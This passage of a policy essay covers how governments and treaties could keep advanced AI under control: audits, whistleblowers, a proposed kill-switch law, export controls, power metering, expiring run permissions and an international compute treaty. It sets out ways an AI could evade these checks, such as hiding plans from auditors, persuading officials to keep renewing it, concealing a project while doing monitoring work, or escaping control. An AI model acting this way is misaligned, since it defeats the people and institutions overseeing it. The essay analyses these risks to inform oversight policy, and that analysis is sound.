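Both of Cotra's rules require an outsider to check that companies comply. Auditors can examine training records, test models and try to get past a company's monitoring, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic. This requires access to valuable secrets, so each audit creates another opportunity for theft.

AI auditors also need to be independent of the companies they examine. Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, earned $52 million from it in 2000, more than half for work other than auditing. Enron collapsed the next year, and in 2002 Congress created a public board to inspect auditors. AI auditors whose income depends on the companies they examine will also be tempted to overlook problems.

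Whistleblowers already know what is happening, so they don't need to be given access. Suppose a company secretly trains its AI to serve the chief executive. If 20 employees know and each independently has a 10% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is 88%. If AI does most of the work and only three people know, the chance falls to 27%. Legal protection makes each person more likely to speak, but automation leaves fewer people with anything to report.

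RAND recommends that governments set up channels for whistleblowers and protect the employees who use them. The Institute for Progress also wants Congress to protect whistleblowers by law, and to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, at least $84 million a year. Some reports will be mistaken, and some may reveal information that helps an attacker, so reporting to a confidential office with technical staff is safer than going to a newspaper. Whistleblowers restrain an AI less than they restrain executives and presidents, because possibly no employee knows the AI's plans.

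### Courts and legislatures in a hurry

Governments often work slowly. Generous and colleagues note that even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade. A legislature can't debate each emergency as it happens, but it can decide beforehand who may act and who reviews the action.

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require large AI companies to keep the technical means to shut their systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after determining that a serious incident had occurred. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.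 Officials would verify the shutdown by audit, remote measurements or a visit.

Acting first and arguing later is sensible when a danger might grow by the hour. But the bill covers only companies that offer the AI to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A model used only inside the company that made it, which is one of Cotra's main worries, would be exempt unless the secretary used the power to update the definitions. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a test, so it is debatable whether the bill would have covered it. The maximum fine for defying an order is $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, which a company about to dominate the world economy might be willing to pay.

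The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* raises a different objection, that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. A power that restrains companies and their AI can strengthen a president. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to the best models before an election while denying it to the Democrats. The center accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict models, but it wants compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. It would also help if a shutdown order lapsed unless the legislature approved it within a few weeks, as with the British Treasury's emergency power over the Bank of England.

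### Preparing for an emergency

Officials can make little use of emergency powers if they can't tell when an emergency has begun. RAND's 2025 report on preparing for a loss of control found gaps at the detection, escalation and containment stages.

At the detection stage, there is no agreement on which abilities would let an AI escape control or which warning signs are best. Most of the evidence comes from developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking. RAND wants governments to agree on a definition and criteria with developers, and to track computing power. It also wants developers and researchers to make the tests more reliable.

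Escalation means passing a warning on to people who can act on it. RAND found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. It asks developers to write and rehearse escalation procedures, and governments to consider making incident reports compulsory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale that could supply the thresholds. At level 2, isolated incidents occur in AI systems that people are using. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, evidence that AI is strategically hiding something, and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work, so emergency powers that began then would come too late.

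RAND warns that firewalls and other ordinary security tools may not be enough to contain an AI, especially if it has gained control of many resources before anyone notices. Developers should prepare containment measures and write safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. Governments should help protect model weights from theft.

Few people have worked on the period after an AI has escaped control, according to Gruetzemacher (2026). China has begun planning. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a national standards committee's September 2025 guide to security emergencies in generative AI services.

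### What governments can do now

The clearest recent test of state power over AI came on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. The order, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m., barred all foreign nationals from the models, including the company's own employees, according to *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled the models late that evening. The company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

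The order shows that the United States can restrict a commercial model within hours, without sending anyone to a data centre. It doesn't show that the government could terminate a system that resisted, because Anthropic complied and the models had no part in the decision. Recovery was also easy because Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The government was much worse at observing. It acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because the government had used no formal tests or agreed thresholds. Anthropic thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and fair procedures.

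The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, thinks such controls can keep AI companies in line (Stan 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). The controls are much weaker against models that anyone can download. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government's voluntary framework for new models excludes open models, and a lobbyist told Axios that it was never the right tool for advanced Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 (Axios 2026, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*).

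The US government has also asked AI companies to supervise themselves. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, with January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

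In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Basu sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, because outside auditors who did their work well would learn things the government doesn't know now. But the companies will hire their own auditors, and a voluntary accord gives the government little power over a company that ignores a bad report. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering making the commitments binding.

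The European Union has stronger legal powers but less physical reach. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market and to fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. But the Commission can't switch off a model that runs in Virginia, and excluding it from the EU market would also cut off any European hospital that depends on it.

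### An AI cleverer than its auditors

There is little evidence that legal and policy measures can prevent catastrophic harm even from weaker AI. RAND's Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar surveyed 24 experts for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026) because the effectiveness of such measures remains uncertain. A superintelligence would defeat some of the checks described here much more easily than others.

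Checks are most vulnerable when they require someone to notice what the AI is hiding. An auditor who tests whether it obeys the law learns only how it behaves during the test. A judge who asks for its reasons may get a persuasive account that leaves out the important ones. Employees can't report a plan that no human knows about. AI from another supplier can help detect what is hidden, but only while it is nearly as capable as the system it is checking.

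Other checks rely on physical facts that an inspector can confirm without understanding the AI. For example, chips need electricity however intelligent the AI running on them is, so an inspector can compare a data centre's power use with the number of chips it has declared. If it has declared 10,000 chips and each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site should draw 14 megawatts. If the electricity company's meter shows 15, about 700 undeclared chips may be running, enough for more than 40 copies of the model in the earlier example. The meter can't show what the declared chips are doing, and it must not be connected to a network that the AI could hack.

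Officials also need to notice less if an AI's permission to run has an expiry date. If the permission lapses every week unless officials renew it with keys they keep offline, the AI stops when they do nothing. The AI could still persuade them to renew it, perhaps just by being useful, and after a hundred uneventful weeks they may renew it without thinking.

A physical switch works for whoever holds the key, including a president who wants to shut down the courts' AI and keep his own. A state can limit this danger by making an AI easier to stop than to restart. For example, three offices could answer separately to the government, parliament and the courts. Any one of them could stop a system, but restarting it would require all three. An AI that wanted to keep running, or a president who wanted to use it illegally, would have to win over every office. But if each office stopped the system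 by mistake once every ten years, the country would have a needless shutdown about every three years.

A country can safely shut the AI down only if its ministries and hospitals can manage without it for a while. Keeping spare staff and paper records doesn't require outthinking the AI, but they look wasteful in every year without a shutdown, and if a finance minister asks the AI where to save money, it may well suggest cutting them. Portugal could still decide to keep them, but it would need the United States to agree before it could install a meter or a switch in an American data centre.

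## Checks between states

Even if the United States had meters on all its data centres, honest auditors and off switches in three separate offices, an American company could still train its next model in another country, or a foreign government could train its own. If either lost control of a superintelligence, the system could reach American networks from abroad, and no American official would have a switch to turn it off.

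A country that restrains only its own developers also falls behind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let everyone else continue, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Researchers might use that delay well, but a government that expects a rival to overtake it has little reason to stop.

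Scher and colleagues at MIRI therefore drafted a treaty meant to eventually cover every country. It would stay in force until people could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. They accept that no government is ready to sign it.

### The draft treaty, step by step

The treaty's first step is to limit the computation used in training rather than what models can do, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. It bans training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23. Anyone planning to use between 10^22 and 10^24 operations must first show inspectors the code and data, and get written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 operations need no permission.

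Training DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model when it came out in December 2024, took about three times as much computation as the ceiling allows, and training Grok-3 took roughly 500 times the ceiling. People could keep using both models, but nobody could train a successor on that scale.

Next, within 120 days, each country must move every set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into data centres that it has declared to the other members. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely, but they must give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction.

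Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Reaching the ceiling within a month would therefore take nearly 400 H100s, and a run on the scale of Grok-3's would take almost 200,000 in the same time. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The treaty would thus be much better at preventing enormous training runs than at catching somebody who went slightly over the limit.

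Tracking new chips is easier because few factories make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell such chips to countries outside the treaty. Taiwan's disputed status complicates this, but nuclear inspections offer a precedent. Taiwan does not belong to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States.

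The treaty also restricts research. Scher and colleagues say this is normally a bad idea, but they support it here because better algorithms would soon make the other limits useless. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, then to give the same protection, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and to fewer than two after two years. A single invention can reduce the computation needed much faster. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it about sevenfold. The treaty would therefore ban research into more capable general-purpose AI, and research that would help people evade inspection. Work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars could continue.

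Governments would enforce the research ban by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But Barnett points out that restrictions on human researchers would achieve far less once AI could do the research, and companies are racing to automate it.

The last step is verification, because each government will suspect the others of cheating. The United States and China would each check the other's compliance with satellites, intelligence and inspections, and a small technical body would coordinate the work. Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on AI development. But inspectors currently need continuing physical access to the chips to learn what the chips are doing.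 Chips that could report this securely by themselves are probably two to five years away.

The treaty also leaves sets of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, enough to run the one-terabyte model in the earlier example, which is as big as the best open models. Scher and colleagues recognize that their limits work only if nobody has yet trained a dangerous model, and that controlling a finished one would take more intrusive measures. They judged the treaty technically sufficient in November 2025, but developers have since trained models that found weaknesses in the internet's cryptography, so their judgement may already be out of date.

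### How governments could lose the chance

In August 2026 Barnett, who helped write the treaty, listed 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI. Three concern control of hardware, four make training ceilings less effective, three involve dangerous models that already exist, and five are political. Barnett rates five of the 15 as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult, and four as reversible.

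The release of a dangerous model's weights is almost impossible to reverse. Thousands of people might download them within days, and a government cannot prove that it has deleted even its own copies. The other four developments in this class are training such a model, releasing one that can survive on its own, finding better algorithms, and finding new ways of building AI. All of them involve a file or an idea, which people can copy with almost no effort.

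Once states lose track of existing chips, they are hard to find again, though the chips eventually wear out. Some chips are smuggled, and governments that expect a ban also have a reason to stockpile them beforehand. Military sites are especially hard to inspect, since even an honest government may not want a rival's inspectors to see what is inside.

A government that refuses inspections can change its mind without anyone having to recall a file or find a hidden warehouse. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union dropped their refusals and let each other inspect nuclear sites, despite deep distrust.

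These ratings are Barnett's judgements, and Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. The list also comes from MIRI, which wants a halt, as its *Summary* (2026) of the treaty shows. Someone with a different view might also have listed developments that would make control easier, such as chips that report their own location or an accident that frightens governments into cooperating. But people who don't favour a halt could still accept most of Barnett's recommendations. Governments would track chips, keep chip-making concentrated in a few places and require companies to report dangerous abilities. They would need much the same information to slow AI down or to enforce a safety standard.

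### Threatening sabotage

A government that doesn't trust treaties could threaten its rivals instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe how this might work. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, at the time.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers already deter each other from trying to get far ahead in a race to superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. In their account, the leader of the race might lose control of its AI, or keep control and use the AI to dominate everyone else. Either outcome endangers the other states, which gives them a reason to stop the project first. They could hack the training run and quietly spoil it, or in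 the extreme case bomb the data centre. If every state expects its rivals to do this, none will try to get far ahead.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that deterrence between states will take effort to keep stable. It recommends that states tell one another in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

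Unlike the treaty, this requires very little trust, and large training runs are easy targets because they depend on tens of thousands of chips working together in buildings visible to satellites. But a state must first detect that a rival's project is about to become dangerous. Suppose 2% of large training runs are real bids for dominance, and an intelligence agency correctly identifies 90% of those but also raises the alarm over 5% of the harmless ones. Only about 27% of its alarms would be correct, so a state that attacked after every alarm would mostly hit ordinary commercial projects. Satellites also could not detect an advantage that came from a better algorithm.

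A threat of sabotage could also start a war. Nuclear deterrence depends on an event that no one can miss, but AI improves a little with each model, and the Chinese government may see a bid for dominance in what the US government considers a new product. A country that is attacked may retaliate or hide its next project better. Iraq continued its nuclear weapons programme in secret after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list surveillance of rivals and the choice of thresholds among the "wicked problems" of deterrence, which are open-ended and can't be settled by technical work alone.

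Barnett raises the opposite worry, that leaders might not dare to carry out their threats and that nobody would believe the threats if so. However, leaders frightened enough to restrain their own companies would probably be frightened enough to act against another country's.

Sabotage also comes too late once a system has spread. If its copies run in 20 countries, attacking the data centre that trained it changes little, and stopping the copies would mean attacking all 20 countries, most of which did nothing wrong. The threat of sabotage, like the treaty, is therefore useful mainly before a dangerous model exists.

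The two approaches are more similar than they seem. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions against a country building superintelligence, but would let members disrupt the project if those failed. The main advantage of their approach is that everyone would know beforehand what counted as a violation, and inspectors could investigate an alarm before anyone acted on it.

### A world body that could overrule states

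Someone has to enforce a worldwide limit, and whoever can do that reliably may be able to overrule governments. A world agency might have inspectors in every data centre and a device on every large set of chips for switching them off. If Kenya's parliament voted to train a medical model with twice the permitted computation, the agency could turn off Kenya's chips. If Kenya had no other chips and couldn't leave the treaty, the agency would have overruled its parliament, as a superintelligence might.

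Kenya may have accepted the ceiling voluntarily, and a state that signs a treaty keeps its sovereignty as long as it can withdraw. But the freedom to withdraw could defeat the purpose of this treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A country that left an AI treaty might develop the banned technology much faster. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a country with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run as large as Grok-3's in about two months.

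A treaty can't prevent superintelligence unless other states can stop a country from building it after leaving, but then leaving doesn't free the country from the ban. No design removes this conflict entirely, but it matters who enforces the ban. When governments enforce it through sanctions, power remains divided among them and some may refuse to take part, whereas an agency that can shut down computers itself doesn't need anyone's help.

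Such an agency would also be worth capturing, because a director, a great power or an intruder who controlled the switches could disable everyone else's AI and keep one system running. The agency would probably need AI to examine thousands of training runs, and a misaligned system doing that work would be well placed to hide a project of its own. An agency this strong would also come close to being a singleton, which raises moral difficulties.

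#### Mutual inspection

The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's weapons without a central authority. Under the 1991 START treaty, each agreed to deploy no more than 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. They told each other where the weapons were, agreed not to interfere with each other's spy satellites, and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. Under an earlier treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors waited outside former missile factories and could weigh and sometimes X-ray the vehicles that came out.

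Mutual inspection can't overrule any government, but it also can't settle a dispute. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the medium-range missile treaty. Russia denied it, no judge could decide between them, and the treaty ended in 2019. Mutual inspection is also hard to extend to more countries. Two countries need one inspection relationship, but the 193 members of the United Nations would need 18,528 for each to inspect all the others, so in practice a country such as Kenya would have to trust someone else's inspectors. START's inspectors could simply count missiles, but counting chips doesn't reveal what they are computing.

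#### A narrow mandate

A central body is less dangerous if it has few powers. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, but it can't close a reactor. It reports what it finds, and governments decide what to do. An AI agency could likewise count chips and measure training runs without having any say over what models are used for or any way to switch them off.

A narrow mandate makes an agency's checks less certain. If it may examine only large training runs, it will miss a small one that uses a much better algorithm. Scher and colleagues would let their technical body propose new limits as the technology changes, and they expect that the research ban may have to grow to cover other ways of building AI. These changes are sensible if the aim is to prevent superintelligence, but they also broaden the mandate.

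#### Vetoes

In the draft treaty, an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China supervises the technical body. Either member can veto the technical body's decisions. Either can also block medium-sized training runs, because inspectors from both countries must approve them. The council adopts new measures only by consensus, which makes it hard to give the organisation new powers. These rules make sense if the main fear is that the agency will become too powerful.

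Vetoes slow the council's response to a new danger, and adding members slows it further. If each member independently has a 90% chance of supporting a justified measure, two members will adopt it 81% of the time and nine members only 39% of the time. The council also approves surprise inspections. If the consensus rule applied to inspections of its own members, the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory, where it would matter most. Members could avoid this by denying a vote to any country under suspicion, but then one member could take away a rival's vote by falsely accusing it.

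#### Expiry dates

The head of the technical body could tighten limits immediately in an emergency, but each change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This would keep most of the speed of a strong agency without making its emergency powers permanent. But a rival state could wait a month for the limits to lapse, or one council member could end a necessary measure by refusing to renew it.

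An expiry date for the whole treaty would be riskier. If the treaty lapsed every five years, governments would have regular chances to correct it, but each might also stockpile chips and ideas to use once it ended. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a fixed term of 25 years, and its members made it permanent in 1995. Scher and colleagues prefer to tie the end of the restrictions to conditions such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems. Someone would then have to decide when the world had met those conditions, and the council members might disagree.

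The safest combination is probably an agency that counts chips and reports its findings, emergency limits that expire, and shutdown switches that remain under the control of the countries where the chips are. This system would respond slowly to a country determined to cheat. With only two months to stop a breakout, governments would need to have agreed on their response beforehand.

### Costs and inequality

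Many people think controls like these would do more harm than good. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty they propose would sacrifice useful AI, end the American lead, hurt companies and financial markets, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and give governments new ways to abuse their power.

The size of the first of these drawbacks depends on what AI would otherwise achieve. Suppose better models would save 500,000 lives a year through medical research, and the treaty delayed them by 20 years. The delay would then lead to 10 million deaths that could have been prevented. With 8 billion people alive, the treaty would still save more lives on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than one in 800. Scher and colleagues mention that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. If that is right, the treaty could fail nine times out of ten and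 still be worth having. But a person who thinks the risk of extinction is one in 10,000 should reject it, as should someone who thinks enforcing it would add as much risk from war as it removed from AI. Exemptions for medical AI would reduce the harm from delay, although the most useful medical AI might be a very capable general model.

Scher and colleagues answer the worry about government abuse by comparing the treaty with what may happen without it, which is that between one and ten people control an aligned superintelligence. This is a good answer for people who expect superintelligence soon, but it is much less persuasive to people who don't, because they would expect tracking researchers and chips to take away real freedom to protect against something that wasn't coming.

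The treaty would also favour the countries already ahead. Two governments would run it, and the rest would join partly under pressure, because countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". India has long refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons that everyone else must give up, and governments might object to an AI treaty on similar grounds. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at the country's AI safety summit in November 2026 that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

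This objection is stronger against the council than against the ceiling. Unlike the nuclear treaty, the draft would apply the same training limits to the great powers as to everybody else. Kenya has no say over frontier AI now, and it would be safer if neither the United States nor China could build a superintelligence. But Kenya would have good reason to demand a seat on the council and guaranteed access to computing power. Participants in Barbados proposed that countries share regional pools of AI chips. Inspectors would also prefer such pools, since they would rather watch a few large data centres than hundreds of small ones.

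### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have so far agreed on much less than this. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The same month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" (more detail in Xinhua, 2026, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*).

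On November 9, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six signatory countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A list that the Dutch government published the next day adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI.

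The signatories of Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, shared warnings about serious incidents, and confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers also promise to be able to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. That goes further than the American kill-switch bill, which would leave out models that a company uses only internally. But the declaration contains no deadlines, and developers have to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

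The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and reports the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that it is too weak. Even if the declaration did cap AI training, the cap could not work without the two leading AI powers.

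Two weeks later, at the Barbados summit, Guterres asked UN members to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. He told the Security Council the next day that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and shared methods of evaluating and verifying their risks. The UN already has a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI that countries could build on, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that leading figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed.

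A year is very little time to negotiate a treaty with inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START on and off for nine years. A year may be long enough for a first step, though, and Scher and colleagues suggest starting with confidence-building measures before imposing any limits. For example, the American and Chinese governments could tell each other where their largest data centres are, as Barnett recommends. Each probably knows most of the other's locations already, so neither would reveal much, and inspectors would later need the same list.
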